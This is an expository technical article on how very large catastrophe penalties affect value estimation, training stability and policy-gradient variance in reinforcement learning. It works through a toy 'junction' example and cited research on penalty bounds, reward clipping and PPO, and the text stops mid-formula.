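# How very large catastrophe penalties affect value estimation and training stability in reinforcement learning

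## How does a penalty for a catastrophe change what an agent learns?

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for training a program to make a series of decisions by trial and error. The program, called the agent, acts in an environment and receives a number, called the reward, after each action to score what just happened. A learning algorithm then adjusts the agent's behaviour to increase the total reward. Researchers have applied these methods to board games, robots, dialogue systems, self-driving cars and, more recently, language models.

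In several of these uses, a single bad decision can do serious harm, such as when a car hits a pedestrian. The simplest way to bring such an outcome into training is to give it a very large negative reward, −C, where C is the catastrophe penalty. The designer tries to choose C to express severity, meaning how bad a catastrophe should count as relative to ordinary rewards. An ideal agent's response to C can be calculated with arithmetic, but a real training algorithm's response is harder to work out and depends on parts of the algorithm that need some introduction.

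### States, rewards and returns

At each step, the agent observes the environment's current state s and chooses an action a. It then receives a reward r, and the environment moves to a next state s′. The agent's policy, π, is the rule that gives each available action a probability of being chosen. An episode is one run from a starting state to an end state, such as a game or a journey.

Actions often have late consequences, so the algorithms work with the return, the sum of rewards from a given moment on. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

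Gₜ = rₜ + γ rₜ₊₁ + γ² rₜ₊₂ + …

*Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) gives two reasons for discounting. It keeps the sum of rewards finite in a task that never ends, provided the rewards are bounded, and it favours reaching a goal sooner. Discounting also reduces the effect of distant penalties. With γ = 0.99, a penalty of 1,000 that is 100 steps away lowers the current return by only about 366.

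Training aims to maximise expected return, which is the average return over all possible outcomes, weighted by their probability. Disasters get no special treatment in that average, so a penalty of 1,000 with probability 0.001 lowers it exactly as much as a certain loss of 1. This practice rests on the reward hypothesis, the idea that maximising one accumulated number can capture any goal or purpose. Murphy leaves open whether this is true, since it depends on what one means by a goal.

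### The junction

A small example, the junction, makes the arithmetic concrete. A vehicle has to choose between two routes, and the episode ends when the trip does. The slow route always pays 0.8. The fast route pays 1 with probability 0.999, and with probability 0.001 it ends in a catastrophe and pays −1,000. Each trip brings only one reward, so discounting plays no part. The expected returns are:

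slow: 0.8

fast: 0.999 × 1 + 0.001 × (−1,000) = 0.999 − 1 = −0.001

An agent that maximises expected return should therefore take the slow route, which has a much higher expected return. For a penalty of C, the fast route is worth 0.999 − 0.001C, which equals the slow route's 0.8 when C = 199. If the penalty is smaller than that, the agent should take the fast route.

| Penalty C | Expected return, fast | Expected return, slow | Better route |
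|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.998 | 0.8 | fast |
| 150 | 0.849 | 0.8 | fast |
| 199 | 0.8 | 0.8 | tie |
| 300 | 0.699 | 0.8 | slow |
| 1,000 | −0.001 | 0.8 | slow |

The best policy switches abruptly as C increases. At C = 150 it goes fast on every trip, causing one catastrophe per thousand trips, while at C = 300 it never goes fast. So if some part of the training system reduced a penalty of 1,000 to an effective 300, the best policy would stay the same, but if it reduced the penalty to an effective 150, the best policy would go fast on every trip, just as it would with no penalty.

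### Learning what an action is worth

The calculation above used the probabilities, which the agent does not have. The learning algorithm must estimate what each choice is worth using only the rewards from the trips the agent has made.

The state value V(s) is the expected return from state s if the agent follows its policy from there. The action value Q(s, a) is the expected return if it first takes action a and then follows the policy. At the junction, Q is 0.8 for the slow route and −0.001 for the fast one. V depends on the policy, so if the agent picks its route by tossing a coin, V is the average of the two Q values, 0.3995. The critic is the learned function that predicts these values.

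A widely used method for learning Q is Q-learning. After each step it forms a target, the number towards which the critic's prediction should move:

target = r + γ max Q(s′, a′)

where the maximum runs over the actions a′ available in the next state. The update then closes a fraction η (the learning rate) of the gap between prediction and target:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + η [target − Q(s, a)]

If the episode has ended, there is no next state, so the target is just the reward. Suppose the critic has trained only on safe fast trips from the junction and predicts 1 for the fast route, with η = 0.01. If a catastrophe then occurs, the gap is −1,001, and one update moves the prediction from 1 to −9.01. The correct value is −0.001, so even with this small learning rate, the update overshoots it by about nine times the reward of an ordinary fast trip.

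A very large penalty does no lasting damage to the value estimates when the critic is a plain table with one entry per state and action. Murphy reports the standard result that tabular Q-learning converges to the right values if the agent keeps trying every action in every state and the learning rate decays properly. Problems of practical size have far too many states for a table, so the critic is usually a neural network. All states share the network's weights, which means an update for one state also changes the predictions for others.

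Suppose a stretch of road with no reward leads to the junction. With γ = 0.99 and correct values at the junction, the target for that stretch is 0 + 0.99 × 0.8 = 0.792. The 0.8 is the max Q(s′, a′) term in the target, which is the critic's own prediction for the junction. Building a target partly from the critic's prediction for the next state is called bootstrapping. It lets the algorithm learn from single steps without waiting for the end of an episode, but it also passes any error in the junction's value back to the stretch before it.

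Value estimates learned by bootstrapping can diverge even without a penalty. Sutton and Barto, whose summary appears in *Learning to Play* (2026), name three ingredients that together can cause this: function approximation (a network or other formula in place of a table), bootstrapping, and off-policy learning, in which the data come from a different policy than the one the algorithm is trying to evaluate or improve. Murphy describes a classic demonstration by Baird with seven states, in which every reward is zero. The correct value is therefore zero everywhere, and the critic could represent that answer exactly, but the updates still drive its weights to infinity. A designer who adds a large penalty C and then sees the value estimates diverge cannot conclude from this alone that C caused it.

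The replay buffer is one of two devices that make bootstrapped learning with networks more stable. It stores past steps, and the algorithm draws random batches from it for its updates. The deep Q-network (DQN), introduced in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013), kept the million most recent frames and drew 32 at a time. Random draws break up the strong correlation between neighbouring steps and average the training data over many past versions of the agent's behaviour. However, they give catastrophes no special weight. If the buffer held nothing but fast trips from the junction, about 3 per cent of such batches would contain a catastrophe. When the buffer is full, new steps overwrite old ones.

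The target network is an older copy of the critic that supplies the prediction in the target. Without it, each update to the critic also moves the target, which Murphy describes as the network "chasing its own tail". The algorithm either refreshes the copy at intervals or moves its weights slowly towards the critic's current weights. Bista (2026), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, presents the replay buffer and the target network as ways to stabilise training when targets change and errors feed into later errors.

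### Learning the policy directly

Another family of algorithms adjusts the policy itself. The policy gradient is an estimate, from sampled behaviour, of how to change the policy's parameters θ so that the expected return rises. For a one-decision episode like a trip through the junction, the simplest version makes this update:

θ ← θ + η (G − b) ∇ log π(a | s)

The factor ∇ log π(a | s) is the direction in parameter space that makes the chosen action more likely. The factor in front sets how far to move and whether to move along that direction or against it. The baseline b is a reference level that does not depend on the action. Subtracting it leaves the average update unchanged, but a good choice of b makes individual updates vary much less. A common choice is V(s), which makes the factor in front an estimate of the advantage, A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s). The advantage measures how much better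 the action is than the policy's average in that state.

For the agent that tosses a coin at the junction, the baseline is 0.3995. The advantage estimate is 0.4005 for a slow trip, 0.6005 for a safe fast trip and −1,000.3995 for a catastrophe. The average over all fast trips is −0.4005, so the expected update correctly makes the fast route less likely. But 999 of every 1,000 fast trips make the fast route more likely, and each has a larger effect than a slow trip has in favour of the slow route. Until a catastrophe occurs, the updates therefore tend to favour the fast route.

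Actor-critic methods combine value-based and policy-gradient methods. The policy is the actor, and a learned critic supplies the baseline. Often the critic also replaces part of the sampled return with a bootstrapped estimate, so the advantage becomes r + γ V(s′) − V(s). Murphy notes that plain policy gradients provably converge to a local optimum for many common kinds of policy, whereas Q-learning with a network may diverge. He adds that policy gradients can have very high variance and make slow progress. A catastrophe penalty affects the actor's update through the advantage and the critic's update through its target.

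### Disruption and lost severity

For the penalty to steer the agent away from the fast route at the junction, learning must remain stable after a reward of −1,000, and the penalty must stay large enough to keep the fast route's estimated value below 0.8.

Disruption, the failure of the first condition, occurs when the penalty reaches the learner at full size and destabilizes training. *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* (van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues, 2016) explains that deep networks are vulnerable because they are highly non-linear, so a large update may "bump" the parameters into a region where the error is high. The size of an update depends on both the learning rate and the size of the error, which makes it hard to choose a learning rate in advance without knowing how large the errors will be. If the rate suits rewards between 0.8 and 1, one fast trip in a thousand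 will still produce an error a thousand times larger than the reward for a safe trip. The agent may then lose what it had learned about states unrelated to the catastrophe.

Lost severity occurs when something between the environment and the policy shrinks the penalty, so the agent smoothly learns to go fast. The simplest example is reward clipping, which limits every reward to a fixed range such as −1 to 1, turning C = 1,000 into C = 1. A finite replay buffer can have a similar effect later in training. In *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*, Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2018) argue that large negative rewards do not solve the problem for a typical DQN, because the critic stops assigning low values to actions that lead to a catastrophe once examples of it have left the buffer.

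Disruption tends to cause jumps in the critic's error or a sudden fall in performance, but lost severity may produce no visible sign during training. With clipped rewards, an agent that always goes fast averages 0.998 per trip against 0.8 for a cautious one, so every training curve that plots clipped reward will rank the fast agent higher. Only a count of catastrophes or of the original rewards would reveal the problem, and a short evaluation could easily miss it because catastrophes happen on only one in a thousand trips.

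Most methods that stabilise training also make the agent less sensitive to how severe a catastrophe is. A method that limits how much any single experience can change the agent also limits how much a catastrophe can change it, and a rare catastrophe affects learning only through a few large changes. Mnih and colleagues clipped rewards in Atari video games and reported that this limited the scale of the error derivatives and allowed them to use one learning rate for many games, but left the agent unable to distinguish rewards of different magnitude. van Hasselt and colleagues objected that clipping changes the objective and sometimes produces qualitatively different behaviour. They proposed rescaling the critic's targets instead.

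*Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) reports the same trade-off in safety experiments on Atari games, where reward clipping prevented the penalty for a catastrophe from exceeding the reward an agent could earn in the rest of a game. The paper suggests the rescaling method as a possible remedy, but warns that it "won't always be easy" for deep reinforcement learning algorithms "to deal correctly with rewards that are extreme outliers in magnitude".

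## How large does the penalty have to be?

At the junction, any penalty above 199 makes the slow route the better choice. That number depends on how much more the fast route pays and how much more dangerous it is. If the fast route ends in a catastrophe with probability p, the two routes tie when

(1 − p) × 1 − pC = 0.8, which gives C = 0.2/p − 1

The penalty has to exceed roughly the gain from taking the risk divided by the probability of disaster. If disaster on the fast route becomes a hundred times less likely, the penalty has to be about a hundred times larger to keep the agent from taking that route.

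| Risk on the fast route | C must exceed |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 1 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 199 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 19,999 |
| 1 in 10,000,000 | 1,999,999 |

Whether a penalty below the threshold is a mistake depends on what the designer intended. With a risk of 1 in 100,000 and C = 1,000, the fast route is worth about 0.99 and the agent should take it. That decision is correct if a catastrophe is as bad as losing a thousand ordinary trips, but C is too small if the designer wanted the vehicle never to run the risk.

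The required penalty depends on the difference in risk between the available actions. Suppose the slow route also ends in a catastrophe on 9 trips in 10,000, against 10 in 10,000 for the fast one. The fast route is as dangerous as before, but avoiding it now prevents only 1 catastrophe per 10,000 trips, so C has to exceed 1,997 before the slow route is the better choice.

The required penalty also depends on the length of the episode. Suppose each route has 100 stretches, with a reward of 0.8 per stretch on the slow route and 1 on the fast one, and any catastrophe comes at the very end and adds −C. Going fast now gains 20 for the same risk of 0.001, so C must exceed 20,000. However, a catastrophe that ends the episode early also deprives the agent of all its later rewards. If the vehicle would otherwise make trips forever, with γ = 0.99 per trip, that loss alone lowers the junction's threshold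 from 199 to about 120. Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, removed this effect from their robot simulations by dropping the "alive bonus", a constant reward for every step the robot survives, because the bonus would have built some safety into the ordinary reward.

### The Minmax penalty

Designers seldom know the gain and the risks in advance, so Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2024), in *ROSARL*, look for a penalty that works whatever the task rewards are. They call the mildest penalty that makes every optimal policy safe the Minmax penalty. By their definition, a safe policy minimizes the probability of ending in an unsafe state, though that minimum may be above zero.

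They bound this penalty using two properties of the environment. The diameter, D, is the longest expected time that any policy takes to reach an end state, counting only policies that do eventually reach one. Controllability is the smallest non-zero difference that a change of policy can make to the probability of ending in an unsafe state. They write C for controllability, but C already means the penalty here, so K will stand for it. The original version of the theory put the threshold for the reward in unsafe states at

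min{R_MIN, (R_MIN − R_MAX) · D/K}

where R_MIN and R_MAX are the lowest and highest task rewards. The reasoning resembles the calculation for the junction. Over D steps a policy can gain at most (R_MAX − R_MIN) · D by behaving badly, and K is the smallest extra risk it can run in exchange. At the junction D is 1, K is 0.001 and the task rewards are 0.8 and 1, so the formula gives −200, very close to the true threshold of −199.

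The group illustrates the problem with a chain walk, in which an agent moves along a row of states. A minimal chain has an unsafe end one step from the start and a goal two steps away in the other direction. Each step gives a reward of −1, except that the step into the unsafe end gives −C, and resting at the goal gives 0. If moves are reliable and there is no discounting, walking to the goal returns −2 and walking to the unsafe end returns −C, so C must exceed 2 for the goal to be the better choice. The formula gives the same threshold, since rewards run from −1 to 0, D is 2 and K is 1.

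If each move instead goes the wrong way with probability 0.4, an agent that heads for the goal ends up in the unsafe state 53 per cent of the time, and one that heads for the unsafe end does so 71 per cent of the time. The choice of direction affects the outcome much less than before, and the threshold rises to about 3.3.

The second part of the original theorem is false. It says that any penalty milder than the formula's value produces an unsafe optimal policy for every reward function. If the goal is one step from the start and the unsafe end is ten steps away, with reliable moves and the same costs, then D is 10 and K is 1, so the formula gives a penalty of 10. But the agent will walk to the goal even with no penalty, because it incurs one step cost on the way to the goal and nine on the way to the unsafe end. The junction is also a marginal counterexample, since C = 199.5 is below the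 formula's 200 and still makes the slow route better.

The 2024 version replaces the exact formula with lower and upper bounds on the Minmax penalty, computed from D and controllability. Nangue Tasse and colleagues show that estimating the penalty accurately is NP-hard, so no known algorithm can do it efficiently in general. A designer can still use the harsher bound, which is certainly sufficient but may be far larger than necessary.

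Their practical method avoids computing D and K. *An Unreasonably Simple Approach to Safe RL* (Nangue Tasse, Nemecek and colleagues, 2026) describes a version in which the agent tracks its lowest and highest estimated state values and uses the difference as the penalty for unsafe transitions. This works with any base algorithm and adds no settings to tune. However, the rule has no equivalent of dividing by a small probability. At the junction, if the estimates start at 0 and rise towards 1, the penalty would be about 1 and the agent would go fast. The rule looks better suited to tasks where careless behaviour fails often than to rare disasters.

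### A bound from the time left to react

Thomas and colleagues instead start from how soon an unavoidable disaster arrives. They call a state irrecoverable if no violation has happened yet but no sequence of actions can prevent one, as when a car is approaching a pedestrian too fast to stop. They assume that from any irrecoverable state, the violation follows within H* steps. For the car, H* is at most the time it takes to brake to a halt.

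Their penalty works differently from the junction's, because an unsafe state lasts for ever and pays −C at every step. An agent that takes an unsafe action can at best collect r_max for H* steps and then −C for ever after. One that stays safe gets at least r_min at every step. Comparing the two discounted sums, they find that safe actions always have the higher value if

C > (r_max − r_min)/γ^H* − r_max

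With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, a horizon of 10 steps requires C above 0.106 per step, equivalent to a single penalty of about 10.6 at the moment of failure. The equivalent single penalty rises to about 173 for a horizon of 100 steps and about 15,100 for 500 steps. The required penalty grows exponentially with the horizon because each additional step before failure discounts it by another factor of γ.

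The proof covers only deterministic environments, where an action either leads to disaster or does not. For random environments, the paper's appendix sketches an extension in which an action counts as dangerous if the probability of disaster is at least p even with the best later behaviour. The extension assumes that the probability of disaster within the next H steps is at least q, and the resulting bound divides by qγ^H − p. The appendix also remarks that q cannot exceed p. If that were so, the divisor would be negative and, with positive rewards, no penalty would satisfy the condition. The bound is useful only where there is a gap in risk, so that every action classed as dangerous is clearly riskier than p. The junction has such a gap, between 0 and 0.001, but many real tasks have a continuous range of risks.

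*Feasibility-Aware Pessimistic Estimation* (2025) applies the same argument to offline learning, where the agent learns from a fixed dataset. It derives a threshold from the horizon and pushes the critic's estimates for unsafe actions below that threshold, instead of relying on the reward alone.

### Cases where no penalty is large enough

For deterministic systems, Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021) prove in *Safe Value Functions* that, under mild assumptions, there is always a finite penalty that makes the optimal controller avoid failure wherever failure is avoidable, while still performing the task as well as the safety constraint permits. Any larger penalty has the same effect. They add that the smallest such penalty is often impossible to compute.

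The guarantee weakens when the algorithm rewards randomness. Soft actor-critic (SAC), a popular method, adds a bonus for varied actions, which is known as entropy regularization. *Viability of Future Actions* (2025) shows that a large enough penalty can then push the probability of unsafe behaviour below any chosen level δ, but not to zero. At the junction, with a bonus weight of 0.1, the best policy takes the fast route on 27 per cent of trips when C = 300 and on about 0.03 per cent when C = 1,000. An agent that only maximises expected return would behave the same under both penalties. With the entropy bonus, anything in the training system that shrinks the penalty from 1,000 to 300 makes catastrophes about 800 times more frequent.

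An infinite penalty does not remove the difficulty. *The Weakest Link* (2026), a paper on training language models under a worst-case limit on a cost, analyses what happens as the penalty for exceeding the limit grows without bound. With an infinite penalty, the optimal policy never exceeds the limit, provided some policy can always stay within it. Otherwise, every policy scores minus infinity and the reward cannot rank them. To address this, the paper sets the limit from costs that good existing answers have already met. Even so, a language model that samples its words gives nearly every continuation some small probability, so it can approach but not quite reach a policy that never exceeds the limit.

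### What an oversized penalty costs

Larger penalties are at least as safe in theory, but in experiments they slowed learning. Nangue Tasse and colleagues trained Q-learning agents to cross a small grid containing lava, with rewards for entering the lava between −5 and 0. Agents given small penalties learned unsafe policies that ended episodes early, and agents given large ones took longer to converge. The penalty that their own method learned balanced failures and training time well. When the agent's moves became less reliable, the method learned a larger penalty, which is consistent with the chain walk.

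Thomas and colleagues saw a similar trade-off in simulated robots when they fixed C by hand. A larger C led to substantially fewer safety violations, but the agent learned to earn reward more slowly. Both results involve modest penalties and frequent failures, so they show the direction of the effect but little about its size at C = 1,000 with a risk of one in a thousand. Massiani and colleagues warn that an arbitrarily large penalty may cause poor exploration or make the numerical problem ill-conditioned, so that small errors have large consequences. They recommend the smallest penalty that is large enough. Very large penalties also make policy-gradient estimates noisier.

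A well-chosen penalty can compete with more elaborate methods. In Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks in which robots must avoid hazards, Nangue Tasse and colleagues added their learned penalty to TRPO, a policy-gradient algorithm that limits how far each update can move the policy. They compared it with plain TRPO and with TRPO-Lagrangian and CPO, two methods that track safety as a separate cost. They set the cost limit for those two methods to zero. The other three methods all had high returns but kept colliding, while the agent with the learned penalty failed far less often but had lower returns. A limit of zero is a hard test for the constrained methods, which researchers usually run with a higher limit, such as 25.

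The group acknowledges that its method handles only unsafe states that end the episode, and that it treats them all as maximally bad, although breaking a vase is less serious than hitting a baby. The group suggests multiplying the penalty by a weight for each kind of harm. At the junction, where the formula gives a penalty of 200, a weight of one half would lower it to C = 100, and the agent would take the fast route on every trip. A smaller weight could therefore remove all caution about a minor harm when the designer wanted only slightly less caution.

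### Penalties in published driving research

Actual penalties are often much too small by any of these standards. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, reviewed 19 publications that used reinforcement learning for driving and examined ten in detail. For nine of the ten, they could compare the reward function's scores for a car that stays parked and a car that drives successfully until it crashes halfway to its destination. Seven of the nine gave the crash the higher score.

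For each reward function, they then calculated the highest crash rate at which driving is still worth as much as staying parked, assuming every drive ends in either success or a crash. At the junction, if the reward is 0 for staying parked, 1 for arriving and −1,000 for a crash, driving is worthwhile as long as fewer than one trip in 1,001 ends in a crash. For the car to drive only when fewer than one trip in a million ends in a crash, the penalty has to be about a million.

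Knox and colleagues converted these break-even points into kilometres per collision and compared them with rough estimates for American drivers. Even under the strictest of the nine reward functions, a policy could crash 2,000 times as often as a legally drunk 16- or 17-year-old and still break even. One of the nine came from a racing video game, where real-world standards do not apply, but the gap for the other eight is too large for imprecise estimates to explain.

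The eight research teams that described their design process to Knox and colleagues had all adjusted their reward functions by trial and error until the agent learned to drive acceptably. That procedure favors reward values that help training, which may not reflect how bad a crash is. Knox and colleagues consider a practical argument for smaller collision penalties, which is that an agent that drives badly at first and is penalized heavily for every collision may correctly learn that it should not move, and then never gain the experience it needs to improve. They reply that designers can start from a policy that already drives reasonably well, or phase the penalty in, without changing how the final reward weighs risk.

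Recent work still picks penalties by hand and runs into the same problem. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares its method with SAC agents that lose either 1 or 1,000 for each step into an unsafe state. In the quadrotor (small four-rotor aircraft) task, the researchers started the penalised agents from a policy that could already follow a flight path, to avoid poor exploration early in training.

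## Why do rare, very large penalties make policy gradients noisy?

Policy gradient methods estimate the gradient by averaging over sampled episodes. This estimate is unreliable when much of the true gradient comes from events that rarely appear in the sample. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2016), in *Safe, Multi-Agent, Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, argue that any penalty large enough to keep accidents very rare causes this problem. Their example is a car learning to overtake. A trip without an accident earns a reward between −1 and 1, depending on how well the manoeuvre went, and a trip with an accident earns −C.

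If the expected penalty from accidents, pC, is negligible beside the ordinary rewards, the agent may accept accidents in exchange for overtaking successfully more often. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues conclude that holding accidents to probability p requires C to be much larger than 1/p. They would like p to be around 10⁻⁹, which puts C far above a billion. A smaller penalty is enough in some cases, such as the junction, where 1/p is 1,000 and a C of 199 suffices, but the required penalty does scale with 1/p.

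### The variance of the return

The variance of the return R is its average squared distance from its mean. With rewards as in the overtaking example, the paper's lemma gives a lower bound:

Var[R] ≥ pC² − (pC + 1 − p)²

The bound follows from writing the variance as the average of R² minus the square of the average of R. Accidents contribute pC² to the average of R², and the other trips contribute at least zero, so the average of R² is at least pC². The average of R lies within 1 − p of −pC, so its square is at most (pC + 1 − p)². Subtracting this maximum from pC² gives the bound. When p is small and C is at least 1/p, pC² is much larger than the term subtracted from it, so the bound is close to pC². For the fast route at the junction, the bound is 996 and the actual variance is 1,001.

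Since pC² is pC multiplied by C, the variance grows in proportion to C if the expected penalty pC stays fixed. Making a catastrophe ten times rarer and its penalty ten times larger leaves the expected return almost unchanged but makes the variance ten times larger. The table applies this to the fast route, with C = 1/p throughout so that the expected penalty is always 1 per trip. The last column gives the number of fast trips needed to reduce the standard error of the average return (the standard deviation of a single trip's return divided by the square root of the number of trips) to 0.2. This is a quarter of the gap of about 0.8 between the two routes.

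| Risk on the fast route | C | Standard deviation of the return | Fast trips needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 10 | 3.3 | 270 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 31.6 | 25,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 100,000 | 316 | 2.5 million |
| 1 in a billion | 1 billion | 31,600 | 25 billion |

Each of these samples contains roughly 25 catastrophes, which is about how many it takes to estimate their frequency to within 20 per cent. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues make the weaker but more general point that an agent needs 1/p episodes on average to encounter one accident, so any algorithm that learns from the expected reward needs at least that many. At the junction, 1/p is 1,000 fast trips, and an agent that makes that many still has a 37 per cent chance of seeing no catastrophe.

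### What one batch shows

Training algorithms update the policy after far fewer than 25,000 trips. In a batch of 100 fast trips, the chance of no catastrophe is 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 90 per cent. The average return in a batch without a catastrophe is 1, so the fast route looks better than the slow one by 0.2. Another 9 per cent of batches contain one catastrophe. Their average return is −9.01, which makes the fast route look worse by 9.81, about twelve times the true gap. The remaining half a per cent contain two or more. No batch of this size gives an estimate close to the true gap, although the average over many batches is correct.

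Changing C changes the size of the rare corrections, but not how many batches mislead the agent. A smaller penalty increases the number of trips needed, because it narrows the gap between the routes faster than it reduces the noise. At C = 300, the standard deviation falls to 9.5 but the gap falls to 0.101, so bringing the standard error down to a quarter of the gap takes about 142,000 fast trips. At C = 1 million it takes about 16,000, and larger penalties barely reduce that number because the rarity of the catastrophe sets a minimum on the amount of data needed.

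### From returns to gradients

To follow the noise into the policy gradient, let a single parameter θ set the probability of going fast to 1/(1 + e^−θ). At θ = 0 the agent tosses a coin, and ∇ log π is 0.5 for a fast trip and −0.5 for a slow one. With the baseline of 0.3995, each trip produces one of three gradient terms:

| Trip | Probability | Gradient term | Contribution to the average |
|---|---|---|---|
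| Slow | 0.5 | 0.4005 × (−0.5) = −0.200 | −0.100 |
| Fast, safe | 0.4995 | 0.6005 × 0.5 = 0.300 | 0.150 |
| Fast, catastrophe | 0.0005 | −1,000.3995 × 0.5 = −500.2 | −0.250 |

The contributions add up to −0.200. Without the last row, the sum would be about +0.05, and the average update would point the wrong way. The standard deviation of a single term is 11.2, which is 56 times the size of the average, and the catastrophe row accounts for more than 99.9 per cent of the variance. Estimating this gradient to within a quarter of its size takes about 50,000 trips, half of them fast, which agrees with the earlier count.

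If all the reward came from a rare event of probability p, the ratio of the gradient's average to its noise would be at most about √p, however large the reward. The catastrophe row alone reaches that limit, with p = 0.0005 and a ratio of 0.022. Including the ordinary trips, which push the gradient in the opposite direction, reduces the ratio to 0.018. Raising C to a million returns the ratio to 0.022 and makes each catastrophe's update a thousand times larger.

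Learning also gets harder as the policy improves, because a safer agent has fewer accidents to learn from. Once the agent at the junction goes fast on only one trip in a hundred, it needs about 2.5 million trips to reach the same relative accuracy. *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles* (Liu and Feng, 2024) identifies this scarcity of accidents as a central obstacle to training self-driving cars.

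Liu and Feng also prove a theorem comparing the usual gradient estimate with one that uses only safety-critical data. Under their assumptions, the usual estimate's variance is at least 1/p times as large, where p is the probability of a critical event. Their assumptions include that ordinary data contribute nothing to the gradient on average, and that the squared gradient is unrelated to whether an event is critical. They expect the second to hold best early in training, but a huge penalty breaks it. At the junction, keeping only the catastrophe terms would reduce the variance by less than 0.1 per cent, because almost all the noise comes from the catastrophes. The theorem describes a learner whose few useful examples are buried in irrelevant data, whereas a huge penalty gives a few examples enormous weights.

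Rare events can hurt policy-gradient methods even when the rewards are modest. *Policy search with rare significant events* compares PPO, a popular policy-gradient algorithm, with CMA-ES, an evolutionary method that scores whole policies and computes no gradient. The task was to choose partners for cooperation. When only one event in ten was significant, CMA-ES averaged 46.2 and two versions of PPO averaged 35.7 and 24.9. However, those events were a hundred times more common than a catastrophe on the fast route. CMA-ES scores policies by their sampled returns, so it too would need to sample enough catastrophes to tell the two routes apart.

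No learning rate fully solves the problem. With a rate of 0.1 and C = 1,000, one catastrophe moves θ from 0 to −50, and the probability of going fast drops from one half to about 2 in 10²². That is the right direction at C = 1,000, but the agent would overreact to bad luck in the same way when going fast is the better policy. At C = 150, for example, one catastrophe cuts the probability of going fast to about 1 in 1,900. With a rate of 0.001, a catastrophe at C = 1,000 moves θ by only 0.5, but even if every update equalled the average, the agent would need roughly 135,000 trips before it went fast on only 1 per cent of them.

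In *Safe Start*, Lam and Meesena (2026) find the same dilemma in a broader class of problems, where an optimizer minimises an ordinary cost plus a rare-event risk weighted by about one over its probability. Their simplest example is finding an extreme quantile of a bell curve, starting from its centre. With a step size of 10⁻⁵, progress was slow. With 10⁻⁴, the first step overshot the answer and the return was very slow, and with 10⁻³ or more the estimates diverged. This happened even with an efficient rare-event sampling method, because gradients at risky solutions can be exponentially larger than at safe ones, so a step size that suits one region fails in the other.

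Long episodes add more noise. The simplest form of the policy gradient multiplies the return of the whole episode by the sum of ∇ log π over every decision in it, so after a crash the penalty counts against every decision on that trip, including the harmless ones. The merging manoeuvre that Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues studied took about 250 decisions. They shortened the effective episode to 20 or 30 steps for some decisions by splitting the policy into a hierarchy of smaller choices.

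### What a baseline can and cannot remove

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues doubt that subtracting a baseline is enough to fix this noise. They argue that it only shifts the problem to estimating the baseline from the same highly variable returns. Their conclusion is right for the junction, but not only for that reason, since even a baseline known exactly would not help much.

Tucker, Bhupatiraju and colleagues (2018), in *The Mirage of Action-Dependent Baselines in Reinforcement Learning*, split the variance of a policy gradient into three parts, which come from randomness in which states the agent visits, which action it chooses in each, and what happens afterward. A baseline affects only the second part. It can still remove noise that originates in the state, because a state's general level of return multiplies ∇ log π, whose sign depends on the action chosen.

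Suppose that one vehicle in a thousand arrives at the junction with failed brakes, that the agent can see this, and that such a vehicle crashes on either route. If the agent chooses between the routes with equal probability and uses no baseline, the gradient term is +500 after the slow route and −500 after the fast one, even though the choice does not affect the outcome. A baseline of −1,000 for that state makes both terms zero. It removes all the noise the penalty caused because the crash was predictable before the agent acted.

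In the original junction, the disaster depends on chance after the agent has chosen the fast route, so using V(s) as a baseline only reduces the gradient's variance from 125.16 to 125.12. No baseline that depends only on the state can do better when the agent chooses by tossing a coin. The estimation error that worries Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues matters much less. A baseline estimated from a separate 1,000 trips would typically be off by about 0.7, which is close to the gap of 0.8 but adds only about 0.1 to the variance.

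Some researchers have proposed baselines that depend on the action as well. Tucker and colleagues expect these to help when a single action, such as stepping off a cliff, has a large effect on the return. If one action always leads to disaster, the noise comes from the choice of action, and an accurate baseline for that action removes it. The noise from chance crashes on the fast route remains. When Tucker and colleagues measured variance on standard simulated control tasks, learned baselines of this kind did not reduce it compared with ordinary ones.

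Replacing some of the sampled return with the critic's prediction reduces the noise that arises after the action. If the critic correctly predicted a value of −0.001 for the fast route, both routes would produce the same gradient term of −0.200 at the coin toss, and the variance would fall to zero. But the critic would first have to learn that value from the same rare rewards of −1,000.

### PPO and the missing upper limit

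PPO, short for proximal policy optimization, limits how far the policy moves, so it might seem to provide some protection. It makes several updates on each batch of data. After the first, the current policy differs from the one that collected the data, so PPO weights each action by the ratio ρ of its current probability to its probability at the time of collection. It then maximises the average of

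min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A)

where A is the advantage and the clip function keeps ρ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, usually 0.8 and 1.2.

When A is positive, the expression never exceeds 1.2A, so the agent gains nothing by making a good action more than 20 per cent more likely. When A is negative, the expression equals max(ρ, 0.8) × A. The gradient vanishes once the action is more than 20 per cent less likely, but if the action has become more likely, the penalty grows with ρ and the clipping does not limit it. Suppose the data came from a policy that went fast on 5 per cent of trips, and the current policy goes fast on 50 per cent. Then ρ for going fast is 10, and a catastrophe with an advantage of about −1,000 contributes about −10,000 to the objective.

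Ratios this large are unusual when PPO trains on fresh data. *Truly Proximal Policy Optimization* (2019) shows, however, that the clip discourages large ratios without strictly preventing them. Large training systems also often learn from data that older versions of the policy collected. Ye, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Complex Control in MOBA Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, ran into this problem while training agents for the video game *Honor of Kings*. Their remedy, dual-clip PPO, adds a second limit when A is negative:

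max(min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A), cA)

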